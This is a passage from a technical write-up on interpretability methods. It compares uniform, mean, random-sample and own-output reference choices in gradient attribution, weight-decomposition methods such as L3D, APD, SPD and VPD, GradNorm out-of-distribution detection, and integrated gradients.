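Training tends to make the average prediction match the class frequencies. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy (the negative log-probability of the correct class), the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p − y, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. If the final layer has a bias for each class, the gradient for class k's bias is the average of p_k − y_k over the training data. This gradient is zero at the minimum of the training loss, so the average predicted probability of each class equals its frequency in the training data. With balanced classes, the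 mean reference is the same as the uniform one, apart from any difference between the training data and the data used to compute the mean.

This argument applies to the mean of the probabilities. The normalised geometric mean needn't be uniform even if the classes are balanced. In the two-class example, the mean of the probabilities was (0.5, 0.5), but the normalised geometric mean was (0.86, 0.14).

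A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that could come next, and some tokens are far more common than others. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the uniform reference gives each a probability of 0.00002. If commas make up 4% of the text, the mean reference gives the comma a probability of 0.04, 2,000 times as much.

Suppose the model gives a comma a probability of only 0.001 at some point in the text. Under D(r‖p), the comma's residual is −0.039 against the mean and +0.00098 against the uniform reference. The second residual has the opposite sign and is about 40 times smaller in magnitude. With a uniform reference, a subnetwork that suppresses commas would be hard to detect on the inputs where it suppresses them.

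D(p‖r) compares the prediction with the reference by their ratio. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.5, the log-ratio against the uniform reference is about 10.1 for every token. Against the mean, it is about 2.5 for the comma and 13.1 for a token that occurs once in a million. Predicting a rare token is therefore a bigger departure from the mean than predicting a common one. Because of these differences, comparing uniform and mean references would be much more informative on a language model than on an image classifier with balanced classes.

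### Logit centring

Some methods explain a single logit instead of a divergence. The size of a logit has no meaning by itself, since adding 10 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A part of the network that raises every logit equally would seem to support the chosen token without changing its probability. Logit centring prevents this by subtracting the average logit from each one, so the logits (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) both become (1, 0, −1).

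Centring subtracts the mean logit from every logit. The subtracted vector has the same value in every position, so it is a uniform reference in logit space, and softmax turns it into probabilities of 1/n. The mean differs between inputs and changes with the weights. Its dependence on the weights is essential, because subtracting a fixed constant from a logit would leave the gradient unchanged. With centring, the gradient for logit k is J_k minus the average row of J, where J_k is the row for that logit, so any effect common to all the logits cancels.

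Anthropic researchers Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Circuit Tracing*. They replace parts of a language model with components that are easier to interpret, then graph how these affect one another and the model's output. For a given prompt, they hold some of the model's nonlinear steps fixed so that each direct effect is linear. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which applies their algorithm to the Qwen-3 family of language models, the effects on a token's logit are computed using its unembedding vector minus the mean unembedding vector. The model obtains a token's logit by multiplying its final internal state by that token's unembedding vector, so subtracting the mean vector is the same as subtracting the average logit.

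Centring is also closely related to the KL gradient. If we weight the gradient of each centred logit by the token's probability and sum over the vocabulary, we get Jᵀ(p − u), the gradient of D(u‖p), where u is the uniform reference. Ameisen and colleagues also weight output tokens by their probabilities when they decide which parts of the graph to keep, but they take absolute values first, so their scores are not simply this gradient.

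The average logit gives every token equal weight, including thousands that make no sense in the context. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a component that promotes the names of all sports would raise "basketball" far above the average token and get substantial credit. It would get much less if we compared "basketball" with "baseball". *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a software library that implements the algorithm, lets users make this comparison by attributing the difference between two logits. By default, it computes attributions for the tokens that make up 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens.

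Another option is the gradient of the log-probability, which for token k is J_k − Σ pᵢJᵢ. This compares the token with an average weighted by probability, so it ignores most irrelevant tokens without anyone having to choose a rival. When token k has a probability close to one, however, the weighted average nearly equals J_k and the gradient almost vanishes.

### References drawn from the network's own prediction

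Using the network's own output as the reference gives a gradient of zero. We can still get information from that output by treating it as a distribution and drawing classes from it. Each draw gives a one-hot reference, with a one for the drawn class and zeros elsewhere.

For the hesitant prediction (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), the first class comes up 40% of the time and gives the gradient (−0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The second comes up 20% of the time and gives (0.4, −0.8, 0.2, 0.2), and the other two are similar. The average gradient is zero because the references average to p. The individual gradients are not zero, and their covariance is

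diag(p) − ppᵀ.

The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ also appeared in the gradient of D(p‖r). Its first diagonal entry here is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Multiplying by the Jacobian on both sides gives Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, the per-example Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the prediction for one input is to each direction in weight space. Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, use it to look for the parts of a network that handle particular kinds of input. They call this matrix F and note that a small change δ in the weights moves the prediction away from its original value by a KL divergence of about ½δᵀFδ. At the network's own output, the divergence has zero slope but nonzero curvature, which is given by F.

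L3D's random references come from other inputs, which changes the relative weight of confident and hesitant predictions. If the network is nearly certain about every input and the four classes are equally common, those references are close to one-hot vectors drawn uniformly. Under D(r‖p), the average squared norm of the logit gradient is then about 1.44 for the confident prediction and 0.78 for the hesitant one. If we instead draw the one-hot references from the prediction itself, as per-example Fisher information does, the values are about 0.06 and 0.72, so confident predictions get very little weight. Matena and Raffel scale every example's Fisher matrix to the same size because examples with large matrices, which they describe as usually atypical, would otherwise dominate the result.

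For a language model, averaging over every token in the vocabulary would take too much computation. Matena and Raffel compute gradients of several random combinations of all the log-probabilities, instead of drawing a few tokens at random, to retain information from the whole distribution. They then approximate each Fisher matrix as a sum of a few shared components, each built from a single direction in weight space.

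They also tested a version that takes less compute and uses only the gradient for the most likely class. This replaces the random draws with one fixed one-hot reference. They ran both versions on a language model with 360 million weights. They counted a component as tied to one prediction if the 16 inputs that used it most all had the same predicted class or token.

| Task | Possible answers | Tied to one prediction, whole distribution | Tied to one prediction, top class only |
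|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 2 | 69.1% | 69.5% |
| Question topics | 10 | 35.7% | 94.7% |
| User requests | 151 | 22.9% | 87.1% |
| Trivia questions | Whole vocabulary | 27.4% | 85.7% |

With two classes, the versions perform alike, as the algebra implies, because the two one-hot references give gradients that point in opposite directions and scaling leaves only the direction. With more classes, the top-class version finds mostly components that promote a single answer. It also finds fewer components whose inputs have the same correct label but different predicted labels. For user requests, these make up 1.8% of its components, compared with 20.5% for the version that uses the whole distribution. Matena and Raffel regard such components as the clearest sign that a method has separated several influences on the same prediction.

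The top-class version did better in another test. Matena and Raffel changed the weights along a component's direction and compared the effect on that component's own inputs and on random inputs. For question topics, predictions for the component's inputs changed 25.5 times as much as those for random inputs with the top-class version, and 22.0 times as much with the whole distribution. They suggest that the top-class version finds influences that dominate a prediction, so disturbing them has a larger effect.

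These results show that changing the reference can change which components a decomposition finds in a trained language model. But they compare one-hot references with each other, not the uniform, mean and random-sample references, and the language model has no known circuits that we could use to check which components are correct.

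## Experiments on small networks with known circuits

Chrisman and colleagues checked how well L3D, with random-sample references, recovers the known circuits of their four toy networks.

### How L3D works

L3D learns two directions in weight space for each subnetwork. A read-in direction measures how strongly the subnetwork features in a gradient, and a write-out direction is the subnetwork itself. The weights of the network under study never change. For each batch of inputs, L3D goes through these steps:

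1. Pair each input with another input drawn at random from the batch.
2. Compute the divergence between the two outputs and take its gradient with respect to the weights, holding the partner's output fixed.
3. Take the dot product of this gradient with each read-in direction, which gives one slope per subnetwork.
4. Keep the slopes with the largest absolute values across the batch and set the rest to zero.
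5. Multiply each remaining slope by its subnetwork's write-out direction and add up the results to reconstruct the gradient.
6. Adjust both sets of directions to reduce the reconstruction error, then rescale each write-out direction to length one.

With 32 inputs and five subnetworks, for example, there are 160 slopes. Chrisman and colleagues set k to 0.1 in the toy experiments, so L3D keeps the largest 16.

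A direction in weight space has one entry for every weight, so storing many directions takes a lot of memory. L3D reduces this by using low-rank directions. The simplest kind, a rank-one direction, describes a change to a whole weight matrix as one column multiplied by one row. Low-rank directions also suit circuits, since a circuit that handles only a few features should need only a few such products.

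The reconstruction error is the length of the missing part of the gradient divided by the length of the whole gradient. Reconstructing nothing gives an error of 100%. At an error of 40%, the missing part has 16% of the gradient's squared length.

After training, L3D scores how strongly a subnetwork affects an input x. It averages absolute slopes over m reference outputs:

impact = (1/m) Σⱼ |v · ∇D(f(x), rⱼ)|,

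where v is the subnetwork's read-in direction. As the squared-error algebra showed, taking absolute values before averaging keeps this score from reducing to the slope under the mean reference. The cost is that the score no longer shows the direction of the effect.

A high score doesn't guarantee that changing the subnetwork will change the output, because the score uses the read-in direction while a change to the weights uses the write-out direction. Chrisman and colleagues therefore also moved the weights along the write-out directions and measured the effect.

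### What L3D recovered

| Network | Task | Subnetworks | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Reproduce 5 features through 2 hidden units | 5 | 19% |
| Circuit superposition | Compute weighted sums of 10 features | 10 | 6.4% |
| Correlated groups | Compute weighted sums of 30 features in 6 groups | 8 | Plotted, no figure given |
| Squaring | Square each of 5 features | 5 | 32% |
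| TinyStories attention block | Predict the next token | 100 | 40% |
| MobileNetV3 block | Classify images | 100 | 23% |

The first network has more features than hidden units, so it stores them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. L3D found one subnetwork for each feature, with an encoding direction almost parallel to the one the network uses for that feature. Chrisman and colleagues link the 19% error to interference when several features are active at once. Moving the weights along a subnetwork's direction mainly changed the output for its feature, and a large enough move switched off the computation for that feature.

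In the second network, the circuits themselves overlap, because each weight leading to an output helps to process several features. The network learned to multiply its inputs by a matrix of coefficients chosen at random between 0 and 3. L3D again found one subnetwork per feature. Chrisman and colleagues estimated the coefficients from the subnetworks' weights, and the r² between these estimates and the true values was 0.92. This measures only how well the relative sizes match, because L3D rescales every subnetwork to length one.

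In the third network, the features switch on and off in groups of five. L3D had eight subnetworks available, used one for each of the six groups, and left two inactive. Without the spare subnetworks, training often got stuck at a poor solution. Each group's circuit should have rank five, but rank-one subnetworks reconstructed the gradients nearly as well as rank-five ones. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that L3D has found a whole circuit.

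The squaring network has four hidden layers and is the only toy model with a strongly nonlinear task. L3D still found one subnetwork per feature. When limited to three subnetworks, it recovered three of the five features instead of blending them. The error fell with ten or fifteen subnetworks.

The correct circuits for the last two networks are unknown. Chrisman and colleagues looked at the inputs with the highest impact scores and judged most of the language model's subnetworks interpretable. One had its largest effect after the word "Thank", where the model predicts "you". The image model's subnetworks seemed harder to interpret even though their reconstruction error was lower, and 40% of them were inactive. These judgements came from reading examples, with little tuning and no systematic rating.

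The toy experiments show that L3D can recover known circuits, including overlapping ones, when it uses random-sample references, but they include no equivalent runs with uniform or mean references.

### How often the toy references were zero

Even matching runs on these networks might not have shown a difference between the references. If each feature is active in 5% of samples, independently of the others, 77% of inputs to the five-feature superposition network have no active features (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). A network that reproduces its input well gives an output close to zero for these inputs. About three-quarters of the random references are therefore almost the same as a uniform reference of zero. For the ten-feature network, the share is about 60%.

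For an active feature, the residuals calculated earlier were also nearly the same under all three references. For an inactive feature, random references and the mean give exactly the same average absolute residual, 0.025, because no reference is below zero, so no residuals cancel.

The squaring network may be an exception, because the choice of reference affects how many slopes L3D needs. Chrisman and colleagues attribute much of its 32% error to the low value of k. With a uniform reference of zero, an output has a nonzero residual only if its feature is active in the input. This happens about eight times per batch of 32 inputs with five features. With a random reference, the residual is also nonzero if the feature is active in the partner, which raises the count to about 16. L3D keeps 16 slopes, so it would keep too few for any batch with more active features than average. Random references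 may therefore have contributed to the error, and a fair comparison would need to tune k separately for each reference.

### Can random references average out non-convexity?

Chrisman and colleagues hope that random references will average out non-convexity, or bends in the loss surface, but the earlier algebra ruled this out for squared error. The same problem arises for any differentiable divergence. By the chain rule, the gradient is

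Jᵀ ∂D/∂f,

where ∂D/∂f lists the slopes of the divergence with respect to the outputs. The reference appears only in ∂D/∂f. Changing it gives the rows of the Jacobian different weights, but the Jacobian still describes the network at its trained weights.

The problem occurs even with a single hidden unit. Suppose a network's output is max(0, wx − 1), with w = 0.9 and x = 1. The output is 0, and a small change in w leaves it at 0, so the slope is zero for every reference, and so is the average over references. Yet raising w to 1.5 would raise the output to 0.5. To detect this effect, a method has to evaluate the network at other weights.

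Different inputs have different Jacobians because they switch on different units, so combining many inputs could smooth out some local irregularities in the Jacobians. L3D combines inputs whichever reference it uses, so this doesn't favour random-sample references.

The experiments that moved the weights test the local slopes more directly. In the squaring network, Chrisman and colleagues found that moving the weights along one subnetwork changed its own output far more than the others. Much larger moves began to affect the other outputs, but still much less than the subnetwork's own. Moving the weights along several subnetworks at once caused little interference. Local slopes are therefore a good guide to larger changes in this network, but the result doesn't show that random references helped.

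### Comparing a network with its own output

Several other methods for decomposing weights instead use the network's original output for the same input as the reference. Two of the L3D paper's three authors, Bushnaq and Sharkey, also worked on all of the methods below.

| Method | How it decides which components matter | Output it compares with |
|---|---|---|
| L3D | Slopes of a divergence at the trained weights | Another input's output |
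| APD | Estimated effect on every output, then a run with only the top components | The network's original output |
| SPD | Runs with randomly weakened components | The network's original output |
| VPD | Runs with randomly and adversarially weakened components | The network's original output |

The own-output reference gives L3D a gradient of zero, as noted earlier. In the regression example, the direction v raised the first output by one unit per unit step. Moving a distance δ along v from the output (4, 4, 8) gives these squared errors:

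- with (0, 0, 8) as the reference, 32 + 8δ + δ²
- with the original output as the reference, δ²

The slope at δ = 0 is 8 in the first case and 0 in the second. A small step of 0.01 changes the first error by about 0.08 and the second by 0.0001. A method that uses the network's own output as the reference therefore has to change the weights more or measure the second-order term, δ². In this example, where the outputs change in proportion to δ, that term is the same for every reference.

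Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which came out a few months before L3D, does something close to both. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) divide a network's weights into components that sum to the original weights. For each input, they estimate how much each component P affects the outputs by taking the root mean square of the first-order changes, ‖JP‖/√n for n outputs. They then run the network with only the top components and train these to reproduce the original output.

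APD's estimate needs no reference because it measures the change in every output separately. Its square is proportional to the second-order term of squared error around the network's own output. It gives every output the same weight, while the average squared slope under random references gives more weight to directions in which the network's outputs vary a lot.

APD's estimate takes more compute because it requires a separate backward pass for each output. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 50,000 passes for a single prediction. L3D needs only one pass per pair, because the divergence reduces all the outputs to a single number. Braun and colleagues suggest that random sampling might let APD use a single pass as well. A random reference already does something similar, since the slope it gives is a randomly weighted sum of the changes in all the outputs.

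Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) trains small networks to predict how important each component is for an input, on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of estimating importance from gradients. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, argue that gradient estimates are often poor approximations of a component's true effect, an objection that also applies to L3D, whichever reference it uses. SPD multiplies each component by a random number between its importance and 1, so it can remove an unimportant component or only weaken it. It then compares the output with the original one and penalises high importance values, so that it marks components as important only when the network needs them. Because each run uses different weights, SPD samples other parts of the loss surface, which random reference outputs can't do.

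APD and SPD both recover the circuits of a five-feature superposition network like the one used for L3D. The mean max cosine similarity measures how closely each column of the true weight matrix matches the direction of its best-matching component. APD scored 0.998 and SPD scored 1.000, where 1 is a perfect match. APD's components were 89% of the correct length, compared with 99% for SPD's. Methods with different references all succeed on this kind of network, so these results are weak evidence about which reference is best.

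The correct circuits can be uncertain even in a toy network. In a network that computes 100 functions with 50 hidden units, APD split the output weights into about 100 components, one per function, while SPD found a single component covering the whole matrix. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that SPD's result is correct and that APD's split resulted from a poor choice of k. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, an interview with one of APD's developers, Filan points out that it is much easier to know what a toy network should represent than how its computation should divide into parts.

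The newest of these methods is Goodfire's adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a language model with 67 million weights. Like SPD, VPD compares the weakened network with the original, using KL divergence. It also searches for the combination of weakened components that changes the output most, while leaving the important ones intact. On average, it marks 205 of about 10,000 active components as important for each token.

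Using the network's own output as the reference avoids the choice between uniform, mean and random-sample references, but the result depends on how the method changes the weights. The VPD model's KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after a 20-step search for a damaging combination and 25.3 after a 160-step search. Setting every weight matrix to zero gave a divergence of about 67. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should withstand every such attack. The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* nevertheless describes the adversarial search as important for finding the components that matter, and as a reason to doubt some subnetworks found by other methods.

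The own-output reference can show whether the network needs a component to produce its output, but not whether the component moves that output toward or away from a typical one. The success of SPD and VPD is therefore not evidence against random references in L3D. The objections in the SPD and VPD papers concern gradient estimates and the need to choose k, not the reference output.

### How to run a three-way test

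The missing experiment is to run L3D on the same networks with each of the three references. The networks should have outputs with unequal means and strong correlations, and some circuits that work only when the output is near its mean, so that the references could produce different results.

One way to build such a network is to set its weights by hand. Braun and colleagues did this for APD, using control inputs to switch on separate groups of hidden units, each of which computed one function. For this test, three groups could set one output to 0, 2 or 4, with each value equally common. Other groups could raise two further outputs together, and one group could always hold a fourth output at 8. The algebra makes these predictions for squared error:

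| Circuit | Uniform reference of zero | Mean reference | Random-sample reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets an output to its mean, 2 | Can find it | Misses it | Can find it |
| Always holds an output at 8 | Can find it | Misses it | Misses it |

The first prediction assumes that the other outputs have zero residuals or don't depend on this circuit's weights. The test should also include trained networks. APD was especially hard to train on the hand-built network, and Braun and colleagues suspect this was because the network itself hadn't been trained. A version with probability outputs and unequal class frequencies could also compare the two orders of KL divergence.

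Each set of three runs should start from the same directions and process the inputs in the same order. The runs should also use the same total compute, including any used to calculate the mean. The L3D toy experiments made 1,000 passes through 1,000 data points, which required about a million gradients per run, so repeating the test with many random seeds should be practical. The researchers should tune k separately for each reference, with the same number of attempts.

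Another run could check the code. Under plain squared error, averaging the gradients over all random references before selecting the top slopes should give the same result as using the mean reference. If the results differ, the code has a mistake.

Comparing the results by reconstruction error would be misleading, because changing the reference also changes the gradients that L3D has to reconstruct. The mean reference gives one gradient per input, while random references give many. A run with the mean could reach a lower error because its task is easier, even if it misses a circuit.

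The scores should instead compare the subnetworks with the known circuits. Mean max cosine similarity compares one column at a time, so a single component equal to the whole weight matrix would get a perfect score without separating any circuits. A better version would compare entire directions in weight space and match each circuit to a different subnetwork. It should also ignore sign, because L3D is equally likely to find a direction or its opposite. Circuits that are always active should have a separate score, since researchers disagree about whether a decomposition should include them.

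## Gradients measured against a uniform output in trained classifiers

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li) provides evidence about the uniform reference in large trained classifiers. Its method, GradNorm, flags out-of-distribution inputs by summing the absolute values of the entries in the gradient of D(u‖p), where u is the uniform reference. A large sum suggests that the input is in-distribution.

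### Why the gradient splits into two factors

The last layer of a classifier receives a list of features h and computes each logit as a weighted sum of them plus a constant. A small change in the weight W_ik, which connects feature i to class k, changes only logit k, at the rate h_i. The slope of D(u‖p) for that logit is the residual p_k − 1/n, so the chain rule gives

∂D(u‖p)/∂W_ik = h_i(p_k − 1/n).

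Every entry is one feature times one residual. The sum of the absolute values is therefore a product:

gradient size = (Σ|h_i|) × (Σ|p_k − 1/n|).

The first factor is the feature size. The second, the output factor, is zero for a uniform prediction and close to 2 for a prediction that puts all the probability on one of many classes.

For the four-class predictions used earlier, the output factor is 1.44 for the confident one, (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), and 0.30 for the hesitant one, (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). If the input with the hesitant prediction also has features half as large as the other input's, its gradient is 9.6 times smaller.

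With many classes, how we measure size makes a big difference. The table shows the output factor when a 1,000-class network divides its probability equally among some of the classes.

| Classes that share the probability | Sum of absolute values | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1.80 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

A prediction spread over 100 classes counts for 90% as much as a certain one under GradNorm's measure, but less than a tenth as much under Euclidean length. L3D uses Euclidean length to measure its reconstruction error, so a uniform reference would weight that error towards confident predictions much more strongly than one would expect from GradNorm's scores.

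### The 2021 experiments

Huang, Geng and Li tested GradNorm on a ResNetv2-101 image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They took unfamiliar pictures, which showed things outside those classes, from four other collections (iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures). The table shows the average AUROC, the probability that a random familiar picture scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, which would be 50% for guessing.

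| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Feature size alone | 74.7% |
| Output factor alone | 81.7% |
| Last-layer gradient (GradNorm) | 86.3% |
| Gradient for all weights | 81.1% |
| Gradient for the first block of layers | 76.4% |
| Energy score, the best earlier method tested | 82.7% |

GradNorm's lead over the energy score, which uses only the logits, was smaller on a second network, DenseNet-121 (88.1% against 87.3%). Its performance also fell in larger networks, to 78.9% in the largest of five. GradNorm is no longer a leading detector, but the experiments still show how a uniform reference behaves. Both factors tend to be larger for familiar pictures, and even first-block gradients separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures better than chance. This makes sense because the residual p − u enters the gradient in every layer, although the gradient separates cleanly into the two factors only in the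 last layer.

An AUROC measures how often one gradient is larger than another, not how much larger. Attribution analyses also usually run only on familiar data, so it matters which familiar inputs get the large gradients. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. Across 56 ImageNet classifiers, the highest predicted probability separated correctly classified pictures from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 84.75%. Gradients measured from a uniform reference are therefore probably larger for inputs that the network classifies correctly, unless feature size offsets this. Someone looking for the circuits behind a network's mistakes would then be working with the smaller gradients.

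### What happens with other targets

Huang, Geng and Li also tried a one-hot reference at the predicted class. The output factor is then 2(1 − p_max), where p_max is the highest probability, so it shrinks as confidence grows. Familiar pictures had larger features but a smaller output factor. Their gradients tended to be smaller than those of unfamiliar pictures, though the two groups overlapped heavily. On the SUN pictures, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted was 48 percentage points lower with the uniform reference than with the one-hot reference.

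Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, tested more variants. Two of these variants draw a class at random, use it as a one-hot reference, and average the sizes of the resulting gradients. One gives every class equal probability, and the other uses the network's predicted probabilities. The table gives the output factors for the four-class example and the average AUROC for last-layer gradients on six pairings of small image collections.

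| Reference | Factor, confident prediction | Factor, hesitant prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (GradNorm) | 1.44 | 0.30 | 90.6% |
| One-hot, all classes equally likely | 1.50 | 1.50 | 85.0% |
| One-hot, drawn from the prediction | 0.12 | 1.44 | 92.5% |

The second row is the most useful for comparing references. For a drawn class y, the output factor is 2(1 − p_y). Since the probabilities add up to one, its average over all n classes is 2(1 − 1/n) for any prediction. This average does not depend on confidence, and the score of 85.0% comes from feature size alone.

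Random-sample references come close to this case when a classifier is nearly certain about most inputs and the classes are equally common. This is why they nearly removed the bias towards confident predictions in the earlier example. They don't remove the weighting by feature size, because h_i appears in the gradient whatever the reference is.

The detection scores aren't a good basis for choosing a reference for attribution, because a detector benefits when gradient size varies with confidence, while a decomposition may work better without that variation. The ranking is also uncertain. The AUROCs varied between pairings with standard deviations of about 5 to 14 percentage points, and drawing from the prediction scored only 69.4% on the ImageNet test, against 86.4% for GradNorm.

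### Weighting of inputs and weighting of output positions

An analysis that pools raw gradients from a uniform reference gives more weight to inputs with confident predictions and large features. If the analysis minimises squared error, an input's weight grows with the square of its gradient's length. In the example, the confident input's gradient is 9.6 times as long as the less confident input's, so it would count about 92 times as much.

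Chrisman and colleagues raise a different objection to the uniform reference, which concerns positions in the output vector that tend to be particularly high or low. Either effect can occur without the other. In a classifier with balanced classes, the mean prediction is uniform, so no position is high or low on average, yet confident inputs still get larger gradients. Conversely, suppose a regression network outputs (8, 1) for half its inputs and (8, −1) for the rest. With a reference of zero, every residual has the same length, but the first position dominates all of them.

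The GradNorm experiments support only the weighting of inputs, not the L3D paper's objection. GradNorm adds up the gradient over all classes, so its scores don't show which positions dominate. Testing the objection would require recording the average squared residual of each class separately, then checking whether a decomposition finds more subnetworks for the classes with large values.

The weighting of inputs affects L3D because it selects slopes across a whole batch. L3D also divides its reconstruction error by the length of the gradient, but if that length covers the whole batch, as it seems to in the algorithm, the inputs keep the same relative weights. Dividing separately for each input would correct the weighting in the error term, but not in the selection of slopes, which happens earlier.

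### Does GradNorm need gradients?

Igoe and colleagues argue that GradNorm's score can be computed without a gradient, because the features and the prediction are both available after one ordinary run of the network. Half the output factor is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. This distance alone scored 93.5% on the small image collections, above every gradient-based score they tried. On the ImageNet test it scored only 81.6%, but multiplying the feature size by the energy score gave 87.9% and beat GradNorm on all four sets of unfamiliar pictures.

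They also tested the idea that gradients measure how much a network would have to change to learn new features. A network can fit a single picture to any target without learning anything general, so they added one training picture per class to the calculation. If the idea were right, using gradients from all layers should have helped, but the last layer alone scored 92.5% and all layers together scored 78.7%.

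Huang, Geng and Li do not appear to have published a reply. The criticism's central point is hard to dispute, because their own derivation contains the two factors. GradNorm's success is therefore evidence about features and confidence, and can't show that weight gradients carry extra information.

This criticism matters less for attribution than for detection. The product formula implies that the direction and size of the last-layer gradient depend only on h and p. In earlier layers, however, the gradient also depends on how each weight affects the logits, which L3D tries to decompose. The criticism is still a reason not to cite GradNorm as proof that a uniform reference finds the right circuits.

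### GradNorm in later comparisons

Detection results depend heavily on the network's training procedure. Krumpl and colleagues compared 21 detectors on their 56 ResNet-50 classifiers, which were trained with different procedures. GradNorm was among the weaker detectors overall and performed at or near its best on the network with the original, simple training. They also found that some modern procedures, such as blending pairs of training images, compress the features and narrow the range of the highest logits. Both of GradNorm's factors depend on these quantities, so the weighting of inputs probably varies with the training procedure too.

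In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores and looked for groups that were statistically tied for best. On fine-tuned vision transformers, GradNorm reached the top group in only one case, for pictures very unlike the training data. It did so in four cases after they filtered the features to keep only the main directions of variation within the predicted class. This may be because the raw feature size includes variation unrelated to the prediction.

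*Open Set Domain Adaptation with Vision-language models via Gradient-aware Separation* (2025) reports the opposite relationship between gradient size and familiarity. It works with CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, and takes gradients with respect to a learned text prompt instead of the last layer's weights. The residual still enters the gradient, but it passes through a different Jacobian. Researchers who decompose a middle layer therefore need to measure the weighting there instead of assuming that it matches the last layer's.

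### Normalising each gradient

The simplest remedy is to divide each input's gradient by its length before pooling. In the last layer, this exactly cancels the feature size and the output factor. The confident and hesitant residuals in the four-class example differ only in length, so normalisation makes them identical.

Results from recent detectors suggest that the remaining direction is informative. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) finds the main directions of the average gradients for each class and scores an input by the share of its gradient's length that lies along them, so the length itself has no effect. In the paper's tests on six benchmarks, this method had the highest average AUROC of those compared. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) also reports that gradient directions stay fairly consistent around a familiar input and become disorganised around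 an unfamiliar one.

These results don't transfer directly to a gradient measured from a reference output. GradPCA differentiates the largest logit, whose gradient doesn't vanish when the prediction is uniform, whereas the gradient of D(u‖p) does. Normalising that gradient can magnify tiny differences. If a network predicts (0.251, 0.249, 0.25, 0.25), the residual is (0.001, −0.001, 0, 0), which is almost 600 times shorter than the residual for the confident prediction but has the same length after normalisation. Swapping the first two probabilities, which changes each by 0.002, would reverse its direction. If the prediction is exactly uniform, the gradient is zero and has no direction.

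The same thing happens with random-sample references when the two paired inputs have nearly equal outputs. In a balanced 1,000-class classifier, only about one pair in 1,000 shares a class. But in L3D's five-feature toy network, if each feature is active in 5% of samples, about 60% of pairs have no active feature in either input. Both outputs in those pairs should be close to zero, so normalisation would fill most of the batch with gradients that reflect small errors in the network.

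A compromise is to divide by the length plus a small constant. The table applies this to the residuals, with a constant of 0.1.

| Prediction | Original length | Length ÷ (length + 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Hesitant | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Nearly uniform | 0.0014 | 0.014 |

The confident prediction now counts 1.4 times as much as the hesitant one, down from 4.8, and the nearly uniform prediction still counts for very little. The constant has to suit the typical size of the gradients, so researchers have another setting to tune.

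Full normalisation also discards each gradient's length, which some analyses need. A short gradient may mean that the output is close to the reference, so there is little to explain. It may also mean that two large effects cancel, or that the weights hardly affect this output. Keeping the original lengths alongside the normalised gradients would let researchers check whether a subnetwork depends mainly on inputs whose gradients were almost zero.

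## Feature attributions when the reference is set through the input

Unlike the GradNorm experiments, most published comparisons of references vary the reference input and assign credit to input features, such as pixels, rather than to weights. These comparisons use trained networks and real data, but some of the differences they find have no counterpart when the researcher sets r directly.

### Integrated gradients and completeness

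For an input x and a reference input x′, integrated gradients gives feature i the attribution

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average slope of f with respect to xᵢ along the straight line from x′ to x).

Each product is the part of the change in f that comes from moving feature i, so adding up the products gives the whole change:

sum of attributions = f(x) − f(x′).

Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced the method, call this property completeness, and it holds for every reference input. A computer has to estimate the average slope from a finite number of points on the line. If the attributions don't add up to f(x) − f(x′), the estimate needs more points. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee used 500 points to explain an image classifier in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020).

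Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, uses a function that is simple enough to work through by hand, f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂. Its two terms don't interact, so each feature's credit is the change in its own term:

- x₁ gets (x₁ − 1)² − (x′₁ − 1)²
- x₂ gets x₂ − x′₂

For the input (3, 1), the output is 4 + 1 = 5. The table shows how the credit depends on the reference input.

| Reference input | Reference output | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ | Total |
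|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 2) | 2 | 4 | −1 | 3 |

The reference inputs (0, 1) and (1, 2) have the same output but divide the same total differently among the features, as with the multiplication network. They would be interchangeable in L3D, because its divergence uses the reference output and not the reference input.

### Constant, mean and random inputs

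Three common kinds of reference input resemble the three reference outputs. A constant input has the same value in every position, like an all-black image. The mean input averages each feature over the data. The random-input version, Expected Gradients, draws many inputs from the data, computes integrated gradients from each one and averages the results.

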